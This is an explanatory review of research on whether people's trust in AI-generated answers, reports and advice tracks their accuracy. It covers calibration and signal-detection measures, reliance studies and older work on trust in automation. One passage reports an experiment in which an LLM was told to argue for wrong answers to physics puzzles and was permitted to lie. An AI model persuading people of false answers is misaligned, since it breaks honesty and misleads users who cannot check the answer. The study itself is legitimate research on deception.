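# Does the credibility of AI-assisted work track its accuracy?

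## What do credibility and accuracy mean, and when does one track the other?

Many people now get answers, reports and code from AI systems, mostly from large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They often act on this material without learning whether it was accurate (correct), so its influence depends a good deal on its credibility (how believable it looks). Psychologists and communication researchers have studied the credibility of human sources since the 1950s, and work on the credibility of computers goes back at least to the 1980s.

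A puzzle about a canoe shows how credibility can fail to track accuracy. A person in a canoe floating in a swimming pool takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool. Does the water level go up or down? Suppose one reader asks a chatbot and gets roughly this reply. In the canoe, the rock pushes aside its own weight in water. On the bottom of the pool, it pushes aside only its own volume. Rock is denser than water, so it pushes aside less water than before, and the level goes down. Another reader is told that the level goes up, just as a bath rises when you climb in, because the rock was not in the water before and anything you put into a pool pushes water out of the way.

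Both replies are short and confident, and both start from a real principle. The water goes down. The bath reply leaves out the canoe, which floats higher once the rock is out of it. A reader who doesn't notice this could easily find the two replies equally believable.

The puzzle comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), in which an LLM discussed questions of this sort with people. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, right or wrong, and gave it permission to lie. People don't give chatbots such instructions in ordinary use, but a reader faces much the same problem when a model makes an unintentional error. Jones and colleagues raise the possibility that unintentional errors are more persuasive than deliberate ones.

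AI-assisted output is work that an AI system produces wholly or in part. It includes each reply, a report that a consultant drafts with ChatGPT, and code that a programmer writes only partly by hand. The evaluator is whoever judges the output, whether a reader, an expert, a paid rater or the user who made it.

### Credibility as a perception

Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, treat credibility as a reader's perception, and most researchers agree that it is not a property of the text itself. Two people can therefore read the same page and find it more or less credible without either having misread it. A physicist and a history student may well disagree about how believable the bath reply is, but its accuracy depends on the facts about the water, whoever is reading.

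The idea comes from research on persuasion at Yale, led by the psychologist Carl Hovland. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students a booklet of short articles on current controversies, each ending with the name of its source. Some students read an article on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Others read the same article attributed to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. The students had rated how trustworthy they found each source five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

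Because the article's wording and accuracy were the same, any difference in how fair or well-argued it seemed had to come from the name. Relying on the name can still be reasonable, since a source's reputation is often the best evidence a non-expert has. But the Yale experiment was about what changes people's opinions and was not designed to test whether the more persuasive source deserved its influence.

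Hovland's group split credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, and later researchers have largely kept the split. Crano and Riffat, in *The Demise of Trust*, describe expertise as the source's perceived capacity to produce valid information. Trustworthiness depends on the source's perceived motives, whether it wants to inform people or to persuade them for its own gain. A source generally needs both, so an expert with something to sell loses credibility, as does an honest person who knows nothing about the subject.

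*Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) applies the distinction between expertise and trustworthiness to computers, although it is awkward to ascribe motives to a machine. Two of its examples make this easier to accept. If a spell-checker keeps flagging correct words, users will conclude that it isn't much good at spelling, which is a failure of expertise. An information kiosk that lists only the restaurants that pay its owner may describe them accurately, but it serves the owner's interests rather than the traveller's, which is a failure of trustworthiness. Chatbots can fail in both ways. In the canoe experiment, the failure was of the second kind, since the model could answer such questions correctly when nobody told it to do otherwise. But a user who notices only that the answer is wrong has little evidence of which kind of failure caused it.

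People can also attach credibility to different things. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) separates the credibility of the source, the medium and the message. Metzger and Flanagin make a similar distinction for Wikipedia, where a reader can judge the whole site, a single entry or the person who wrote it. For a chatbot, the equivalents would be the system, a single answer and perhaps the colleague who pasted that answer into a report under their own name. Someone who thinks chatbots are unreliable in general may still find a particular answer entirely convincing. So a survey about ChatGPT and an experiment on single answers can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other.

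Tseng and Fogg list four origins of perceived credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as the belief that computers are objective. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through such things as a prize, a title, or a magazine's test of tax software. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, as when people judge a web page by its design. Experienced credibility comes from first-hand use over time.

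The list was meant as a vocabulary for designers, but it also suggests when credibility may track accuracy. A general assumption about computers provides no information about whether the canoe reply is right, and the reply's appearance helps only if good-looking replies tend to be right. A magazine's test is informative if the magazine tested the right thing. Experience is informative too, but only if users find out when the system was wrong. Someone who never learns whether the canoe reply was right has used the chatbot without learning how accurate it is.

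### Accuracy, including the accuracy of verdicts

An output is accurate when it matches the ground truth, a standard that does not depend on the evaluator's impression. In the canoe example, that standard is physics, and anyone can check the answer with a toy boat in a tub.

Researchers also use the word "accuracy" for readers' judgements of how accurate something is. Questionnaires on credibility often include an item on accuracy, and Huschens and colleagues follow an established definition of message credibility as a person's judgement of whether the content is true. Such ratings are guesses at accuracy. If a hundred readers rate the bath reply "highly accurate", their ratings measure its credibility, even though the reply is wrong.

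Not every output is right or wrong as a whole. A ten-page report may contain two hundred claims, most of them correct, and then its accuracy is better thought of as a share of claims, with some allowance for how much each one matters. (A wrong date in a footnote and a wrong dose in a treatment plan should hardly count the same.)

Some AI-assisted output is itself an evaluation, such as a peer review of a scientific paper, a grade for a student's essay, or a fact-check of a politician's claim. This kind of output is accurate when its verdicts are right. A fact-check that marks a true claim as false is inaccurate however many sources it links to, and a courteous, detailed review can be wrong that a proof has a gap in its third step. A person then judges the AI system's evaluation, and can easily mistake their agreement with it for its correctness. An editor who agrees with a review has found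 it credible, but someone has to check it against the paper to learn whether it is accurate.

The ground truth is hard to get for some outputs, and for others there may be none that everybody accepts. Jones and colleagues mention historical, interpersonal and political matters that nobody ever decisively resolves. Asking whether credibility tracks accuracy makes sense only where there is a standard for accuracy. This is one reason researchers favour quiz questions with known answers, although much of what people ask chatbots about is less clear-cut.

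### Trust, reliance and the two ways to be wrong

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, insist on distinguishing the two, partly because researchers measure trust with questionnaires but can measure reliance by observing what people do, for instance how often they change their own answer after seeing the system's. Most such work borrows its definition of trust from the automation researchers Lee and See, who also require that the person have something at stake.

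People usually rely on what they trust, but they can do one without the other. A student with an essay due at midnight may copy a paragraph from a chatbot she thinks is unreliable, and an engineer who highly trusts a tool may still check its output because his firm requires it. Credibility differs from both trust and reliance. It includes perceived expertise as well as perceived good faith, and people can find a reply about a canoe credible when they have nothing at stake.

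More trust is not always better. Overtrust is more trust than the system's accuracy warrants, and undertrust is less. Scharowski and colleagues add that distrust is also warranted when a system is bad, a point they think the field has neglected.

For a single output the possibilities come down to four.

| | The output is correct | The output is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator believes it | Justified belief | Gullibility error |
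| The evaluator doubts it | Incredulity error | Justified doubt |

The names of the two errors come from the literature that Tseng and Fogg review. They describe the gullibility error as perceiving a product to be credible when it is not, yet a page or so earlier they define credibility as something that exists only in perception. On that definition, the error could never happen. Their definition of the error should instead compare perceived credibility with accuracy, or something close to it. The gullibility error is then believing an incorrect output, and the incredulity error is doubting a correct one.

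They also note that schools and libraries teach people to avoid gullibility, while no outside group works to reduce incredulity, which leaves that job to the people who build the systems. Those builders profit when users believe more, so they are an odd choice to balance the two. Incredulity still matters, because someone who dismisses a correct warning about two medicines because "it's only a chatbot" has made as real a mistake as someone who believes a false one.

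General advice to trust outputs more, or to trust them less, doesn't solve this problem. Someone who sees the two canoe replies on different days and believes both makes a gullibility error about the bath, while someone who doubts both makes an incredulity error about the rock. Changing one's overall readiness to accept outputs, which psychologists call response bias, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To make fewer of both, the evaluator has to tell accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

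### Three meanings of "track"

People who say that credibility tracks accuracy, or fails to, may have quite different things in mind.

Credibility can track accuracy in three ways. The first is a match of averages, as when a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a reader believes 70 of its answers. The second is discrimination, which means that the reader believes the correct answers more than the incorrect ones. The third is responsiveness, which means that the reader's belief rises when the system improves and falls when it gets worse or moves to a subject where it is weaker.

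The averages can match even when the reader has no discrimination. Suppose the reader chooses which 70 answers to believe by drawing lots or, more realistically, by some feature unrelated to whether an answer is right. About 49 of the believed answers will be correct and 21 wrong, while about 21 of the 30 doubted answers will be correct and 9 wrong. The reader will make about 21 gullibility errors and 21 incredulity errors, or 42 in all, even though their overall level of belief is exactly right. Someone who believed every answer would make 30 errors.

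Conversely, suppose a reader feels 99 per cent sure of every correct answer and 95 per cent sure of every incorrect one. This reader discriminates perfectly, because each correct answer gets more credence than each incorrect one, but is still far too confident in the incorrect ones.

Responsiveness, meaning whether belief changes when accuracy does, is separate from both matching a system's overall accuracy and telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A reader who always believes seven answers in ten will match a system that is right seven times in ten, but only by luck, and the match ends when an update makes the system worse. A reader who hears the score after every batch of questions can adjust their overall belief sensibly without being able to say which answers were wrong.

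Jones and colleagues built their experiments around this last distinction. In the first four conversations, the AI adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued for either the true answer or the false one. This design tests for two effects, either of which could occur without the other. Comparing the groups shows whether people come to rely more on an adviser with a better record, and comparing true with false arguments shows whether people are more easily persuaded of the true answer.

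Which meaning matters depends on who is relying on the AI. A hospital choosing between two AI tools needs to judge correctly how good each one is, but its staff don't have to spot every bad output if someone else checks. A patient who has a single answer about a symptom, and no one to check it, gets little help from knowing that the tool is usually right. The patient needs discrimination, the ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one, on a subject they know little about.

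Responsiveness also requires that the evaluator learn how accurate the system is. This is easy with the canoe puzzle, because the answer can appear on the screen a second later. Jones and colleagues point out that the outcome of financial or dietary advice may take years to show. When a job application fails, nobody can say how much the chatbot's help with the cover letter contributed to the failure.

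## How can perceived quality be measured separately from actual quality?

To find out whether credibility tracks accuracy, researchers need the evaluator's rating of each output and a verdict based on the ground truth. They can then use a few standard formulas to separate calibration (whether confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct) from discrimination (whether correct outputs receive higher confidence than incorrect ones).

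### Measures for stated confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied two of these formulas to people's estimates of how likely a chatbot's answers were to be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and so on), finds the gap within each bin, and weights each bin by the number of answers in it:

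$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. For that bin, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers that are correct. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, an ECE of 0.2 can come from overconfidence, underconfidence, or a mixture.

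The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It compares every correct answer with every incorrect one and counts how often the correct answer got more confidence:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{RW} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \sum_{j=1}^{W} s(r_i, w_j)$$

$R$ is the number of right answers and $W$ the number of wrong ones. The evaluator's confidence in the $i$th right answer is $r_i$, and their confidence in the $j$th wrong answer is $w_j$. The score $s$ is 1 when $r_i$ is higher than $w_j$, 0 when it is lower and, by convention, 0.5 when they are equal. An AUC of 1 means that the evaluator was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, while guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5.

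Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct and that two evaluators rate them all.

| | Confidence in the 70 correct answers | Confidence in the 30 incorrect answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Evaluator B | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 1 |

All of A's ratings fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70 per cent, so A's ECE is 0. A's AUC is only 0.5, no better than chance, because every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer is a tie. B's ratings fall in two bins. The 70 correct answers have a gap of 0.05 and contribute 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 to the ECE. The 30 incorrect answers have a gap of 0.85 and contribute 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. B is therefore poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29, but has a perfect AUC of 1 because B rates every correct answer above every incorrect one.

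B's fault is easier to repair than A's. Anyone who checks a few dozen answers will notice that the ones B rated 95 are right and the ones B rated 85 are wrong, and can then use the ratings to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling A's ratings would not show which answers to check.

ECE also depends on the bins. With five bins instead of ten, all of B's ratings fall in the 80 to 100 per cent bin, where average confidence is 92 per cent and accuracy is 70 per cent. The ECE drops to 0.22, although B's answers and ratings are the same. Comparing ECEs from two studies is therefore unwise without checking which bins were used in each.

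### Measures for accepting and rejecting

People who use a chatbot at work seldom state a probability. They use the answer or they don't. For decisions of this kind researchers borrow signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to how people detect faint sounds and lights. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who accept or reject an AI system's recommendation. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect advice that they accept. Discrimination is then $d'$ (read "d-prime"), and response bias is $c$, for criterion:

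$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})\bigr]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Someone who accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often has a $d'$ of 0. The value of $c$ is negative for someone who generally tends to accept advice and positive for someone who generally tends to reject it.

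Suppose two evaluators judge the same 100 answers, 70 of which are correct. The lenient evaluator accepts 80 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the incorrect ones, while the strict evaluator accepts 60 per cent and 20 per cent. Both have a $d'$ of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling right from wrong, but $c$ is −0.29 for the lenient evaluator and +0.29 for the strict one. The lenient evaluator rejects 14 correct answers and accepts 12 incorrect ones, for a total of 26 errors. The strict evaluator rejects 28 correct answers and accepts 6 incorrect ones, for a total of 34. If only 30 of the answers were correct, the totals would swap. Leniency therefore leads to fewer errors when the system is usually right but more when it is usually wrong, so an error count alone can't show which evaluator is better at telling right from wrong.

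This separation works only if a change in readiness doesn't also change $d'$. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested that assumption by asking LLMs whether texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 per cent reliably shifted $c$ in all 14 comparisons where the models weren't giving nearly the same answer to everything, and shifted $d'$ in only three. People may behave differently, but researchers could run the same check on them.

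The formulas also break down at the extremes. If someone accepts everything, both rates are 1 and $z$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds a half to each count and one to each total. When the totals differ, this correction gives a non-zero $d'$ even to someone who accepts everything. If Evaluator B accepts any answer that seems more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and so accepts all 100, the corrected $d'$ is about 0.3, only because there are more correct answers than incorrect ones. B's ratings had an AUC of 1, but all of that information is lost when they are cut off at 50 per cent.

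### Base rates and the choice of items

Always accepting what a system produces can be sensible. Suppose a system's base rate of correct answers is 95 per cent. Someone who accepts everything makes five errors in 100. The lenient evaluator from the last example would reject 19 correct answers and accept two incorrect ones, making 21 errors. Yet a researcher who looks only at the five incorrect answers would record an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent for the first person and 40 per cent for the second, and might well recommend that the first be more like the second. That advice is good only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for the dose of a drug but almost certainly isn't for the spelling of a street name.

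Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this confusion in published work. In several studies, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. The researchers who ran those studies nevertheless concluded that people over-relied on the AI, because most of the lost points came from accepting wrong advice.

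Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. A person over-relies on the AI when this probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. They calculate the best score anyone could reach with that information, and the best score for someone who follows the AI as often as the participant did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the second score and the participant's actual score is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. Their minimum standard is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and always following the human, and a person's case-by-case judgement adds value only if it beats both.

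Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. The AI systems were mostly specialised classifiers, with ChatGPT 3.5 in one dataset, and were right in 77 per cent of cases. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Using the formulas above, these averages give a $d'$ of roughly 0.4 and a $c$ of roughly 0.6, which means that people distinguished only weakly between right and wrong AI answers and had a marked tendency to reject both.

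The relevant base rate here is lower than 77 per cent, because people and AI agree on many of the easy cases. The AI correctly contradicted the person in 21 per cent of all cases and incorrectly in 13 per cent, so it was right in about 62 per cent of disagreements. By the same averages, people ended up right in about 52 per cent of disagreements. They would have done better by following the AI's advice every time, although someone better at telling correct advice from incorrect could have done better still.

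Experiments seldom match the error rate of everyday AI use, because a session would then contain too few errors to learn much from. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes about two errors in 40 questions. Researchers therefore pick harder questions. Steyvers and colleagues sampled questions across the range of the models' own confidence, which lowered accuracy to between 50 and 63 per cent. Others use only questions that the AI gets wrong.

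This is legitimate, but it changes what the results mean. Suppose someone has learned from experience that a chatbot is right nine times in ten, and so rates every answer 90 per cent likely to be right. On a set of questions where the chatbot is right 55 per cent of the time, their ECE is 0.35 and they look badly overconfident, though their belief is correct for ordinary use. AUC and $d'$ don't depend directly on the mix of right and wrong answers, but they can still fall if right and wrong answers to the chosen questions look unusually alike.

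Over-reliance rates are especially hard to compare across studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested for over-reliance on 122 items where the AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the items the AI got right. On the items it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could easily be chance. The study interprets this difference as over-reliance, though the help did not make people less accurate on the items the AI got wrong.

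In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions together with AI systems. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7 per cent of cases where they had started out correct, and they missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to use correct help. But when several AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10 per cent. A single over-reliance rate therefore depends heavily on how often the AI systems in the test agree on a wrong answer.

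### Trust questionnaires and what people do

Many studies ask people how much they trust the system instead of recording their decisions. The most widely used questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Scharowski and colleagues tested it on 1,485 people, who watched videos of AI systems performing well or badly, including a chatbot that said the sky was brown. Scores differed very clearly between the good and bad systems. However, the items did not form a single dimension from distrust to trust, which the scale's designers had assumed they would.

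A model with trust and distrust as separate factors fitted the answers better, though it still missed one of the researchers' three criteria for good fit. Someone can therefore partly trust and partly distrust a system at the same time, which a single average over all 12 items hides. The seven trust items are all worded positively and the five distrust items negatively, so part of the split may come from how people respond to wording.

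Even a sound questionnaire may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. Across all participants the correlation was 0.43, so self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two groups and a statistically uncertain −0.17 in the third. This pattern can arise when some versions of a system raise both trust and agreement with its advice, but the more trusting users of any one version agree less. If that happened here, the questionnaire could help rank versions of a system but would mislead anyone using it to identify gullible users.

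Interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) suggest that students trusted AI answers less than those of human experts but relied on them more, partly because social barriers kept them from approaching the experts. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. Its experiment instead asks participants about their trust after each decision.

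Ratings of single cases seem to reflect a system's actual performance more than a general questionnaire does. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK one of five sets of 15 predictions from an image classifier that looks for skin cancer. The sets differed in how often and in what way the classifier was wrong. Which set people saw explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in their case-by-case trust ratings, and almost none (0.2 per cent) of the variation in a 30-item trust questionnaire they completed afterwards.

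*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, found that two common behavioural measures ignore correctness: how often people agree with the AI, and how often they switch to its answer. Neither distinguishes people who follow only good advice from people who follow any advice. Agreement can also be a coincidence. Someone who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will agree with a chatbot about it without relying on the chatbot. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice.

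This method requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. Few people do this when they use a chatbot, and with a ten-page report it is hard to say what would count as the reader's first answer. The participants were also novices at the task in 20 of the studies, and seven studies simulated the AI system.

### When ratings stand in for quality

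Everything so far depends on someone knowing which outputs are correct. Often nobody does, or finding out takes a lot of time or money, so user ratings serve as the standard of quality. Public chatbot leaderboards, for example, rely largely on users' preferences.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how a model's description affects such ratings. Each of 162 people worked with one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, they read a web page that described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Those who read the flattering description initially rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work depended on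 the actual model, not the description. How much people's impressions changed had almost no relation to how well they did the tasks, and was related instead to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it.

The measure of "how well they had done" may be unreliable, though. GPT-5 scored the work, and human raters agreed with it about as well as they agreed with one another. That may be good enough for an image that had to resemble a target, but another task was to invent funny acronyms, which has no correct answer. Noise in these scores would weaken their relation to people's impressions. The effect of the description is more certain because it doesn't depend on GPT-5's scores. People who read different descriptions of the same model gave different ratings, so the ratings must reflect something besides the model's quality.

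Asking evaluators specifically about accuracy runs into the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of supposedly separate qualities. Researchers have documented this in human essay markers for decades, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures it in LLMs that mark essays. In Ventura and colleagues' skin cancer study, people rated each prediction for trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93.

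A correlation that high doesn't prove a halo effect, because ratings will also match if people sensibly trust a prediction exactly as much as they think it is accurate. Either way, the second and third scales add little information to the first. To detect a halo effect, a researcher has to change one quality of an output and see whether ratings of its other qualities change too.

Some questions have no standard for measuring actual quality. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and hurts their head. The path's length can be checked, but whether the advice was good depends on what the hiker wanted, what else they could have done and how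 the storm was going to develop.

Benk and Sokol argue that measures of calibrated trust suit only problems with known options and outcomes, and that researchers often simplify open-ended problems to make them fit. They make the same complaint about Guo and colleagues' framework, which needs a score for every possible outcome. The objection limits where the formulas apply, but much of what people ask AI systems is closer to a factual question, such as how long a path is, than to a judgment, such as whether walking it is wise. A long report usually contains both kinds of claim, and researchers can at least score the factual ones.

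### A trial that holds quality constant

Researchers can also test ratings without an independent measure of quality. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) did this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They made peer reviews longer without making them better, then checked whether their ratings rose.

Researchers chose ten papers from a conference and took one review of each at random. They padded each review by hand without adding information, by turning the headings of the review form into opening sentences, repeating the summary in other sections, pasting in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The original reviews were 200 to 300 words long (mean 268), and the padded versions were 600 to 850 (mean 755). The 458 evaluators had reviewed or handled other papers at the conference and had not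 seen these reviews. Each received one paper with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random, and scored the review's quality from 1 to 7.

The original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. The effect size, $\tau$, is the probability that a padded review gets a higher score than the original when one evaluator of each is drawn at random, with ties counted as a half, as in the AUC. No effect would give 0.5, and the result was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69). The more senior evaluators, who oversee other reviewers, showed a similar bias (0.61).

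Padding also raised the scores for specific criteria, which supports a halo effect in a way that correlations can't. Coverage scores rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. That increase is arguably justified, because a review with a fuller summary does cover more, even if the summary comes straight from the abstract. The increases of 0.31 points for how well the review supported its claims and 0.25 for how well the reviewer understood the paper are harder to justify, since the padding added no new support or sign of understanding.

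The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study and whose scores affected nobody, so they might take more care if a prize or a career depended on the result. Ten reviews from one field are also a small sample, however many people read them. But because each evaluator was randomly assigned a version, differences between evaluators can't easily explain the result. Earlier studies had found that length went with better ratings, but couldn't show whether the longer reviews were in fact better. Goldberg and colleagues have since warned that the same bias can make LLMs look better than they are in studies of AI peer review.

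In a separate, much larger part of the project, the researchers measured how often evaluators disagree. They collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews and compared pairs of evaluators who had scored the same two reviews. A pair disagreed if they preferred different reviews, and ties were discarded. Evaluators disagreed in 28 to 32 per cent of these comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random scoring. Reviewers of papers at the same conference in 2016 had disagreed about as often.

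Disagreement on this scale limits how well any single rating can track quality. If one of the two reviews really is better and evaluators make mistakes independently, a disagreement rate of 30 per cent implies that each evaluator picks the better review about 82 per cent of the time. The true figure could well be lower, because evaluators who share a preference for longer reviews will agree with one another whether or not they are right. Averaging over more evaluators reduces individual errors but does not remove this shared bias.

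Some evaluators also have a stake in the verdict. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated both reviews, one recommending acceptance of their paper and the other recommending rejection. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar scores from people other than the author. On average, authors scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher, two and a half times the effect of padding.

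## What did research on trust in automation find before chatbots?

Long before chatbots, engineers and psychologists studied whether people's trust in automation tracked its reliability in flying aircraft, steering ships and running factories. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Researchers could simulate a machine, choose when it would fail and watch what its operator did, which is much harder with a chatbot.

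Accidents gave this research some urgency. When the navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. But people also rejected machines that would have helped them, as some operators did when paper mills introduced automatic controllers.

### Operators of a simulated plant

*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) traces research on calibrated trust to Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a machine's supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust" to the machine's trustworthiness. Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray later studied how people do this in simulated pasteurisation plants. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes Lee and Moray's version, in which the operator ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual.

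Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments with such a plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, while Lee introduced faults. Each fault affected trust over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. That is a very good fit for psychology, though some of it comes from the individual biases, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

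Lee and See describe the delay in trust with a first-order differential equation. A simple version is:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau}$$

Here $T$ is trust, $C$ is the level at which trust would settle if the machine kept performing as it does now, and $\tau$ is a time constant, which is larger for people who adjust slowly. Suppose $\tau$ is five trials, and an operator's trust has settled at 90 out of 100 when a lasting fault lowers $C$ to 50. After five trials the gap of 40 points has shrunk to about 15, so trust is around 65. After ten trials it is around 55. If 50 is the right level of trust in the faulty machine, the operator overtrusts it for a while despite adjusting in the right direction. After a repair, the same delay causes the operator to undertrust it.

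This version of the equation gives successes and failures equal weight, but failures lower trust much more than successes raise it, according to the earlier research that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* summarises. Lee and See add that trust depends heavily on a machine's worst behaviour, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant error. This makes some sense, because an operator can correct for a pump that always runs 10 per cent slow.

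In 1996 Muir and Moray reported that operators used automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Both habits limit what operators can learn about how well the automation works. Someone who runs a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would have run it, and Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust didn't fully recover when reliability improved. Operators who trust the controller seldom look at it, so they miss the occasional fault that would have lowered their trust. As a result, if two operators start with slightly different levels of trust in the same machine, one can end up running it fully automatically and the other fully by hand.

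### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these two failures their usual names. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They also described "abuse", when designers and managers automate a job without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

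Misuse and disuse are behaviors, unlike the gullibility and incredulity errors, which are errors of belief. For example, an operator who trusts a machine may still leave it off because there is no time to set it up.

How much people rely on a machine can change even when the machine doesn't. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms tended to slow people's responses to warnings. Gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

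### What trust rests on

In a 2004 review, Lee and See brought this research together in a framework that most later studies cite. They argue that trust in a machine is based on information about its performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the machine does and has done. A driver whose satnav has brought her home on time for a year trusts it because of its performance. Process is how the machine works. If the driver knows that the satnav estimates traffic from other drivers' phones, she can guess that its estimates will be worse on a nearly empty road. Purpose is why the machine was built. A lorry driver who knows that the satnav was designed for cars has good reason to doubt it near a low bridge, however good its record.

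Performance and purpose correspond roughly to expertise and motive in Hovland's research on human sources. Process has no counterpart there, and it may be the most useful of the three when a machine is used in a new situation. Trust also tends to be sturdier when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one.

Muir expected operators to base their trust on the machine's predictability at first and to develop faith in it only later. In Muir and Moray's experiments faith came first, apparently because operators had read a description of what the machine was for before they saw it work. In later attempts to repeat the result, dependability was the best predictor of early trust. Lee and See think the order depends on what information people get first. That could explain either result, but it also makes the claim hard to refute.

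People don't always reason carefully from this information. Lee and See thought people often judge a machine by the category it seems to belong to, or by how it makes them feel. They warned that software's good manners could lead people to put it in the wrong category and expect too much of it.

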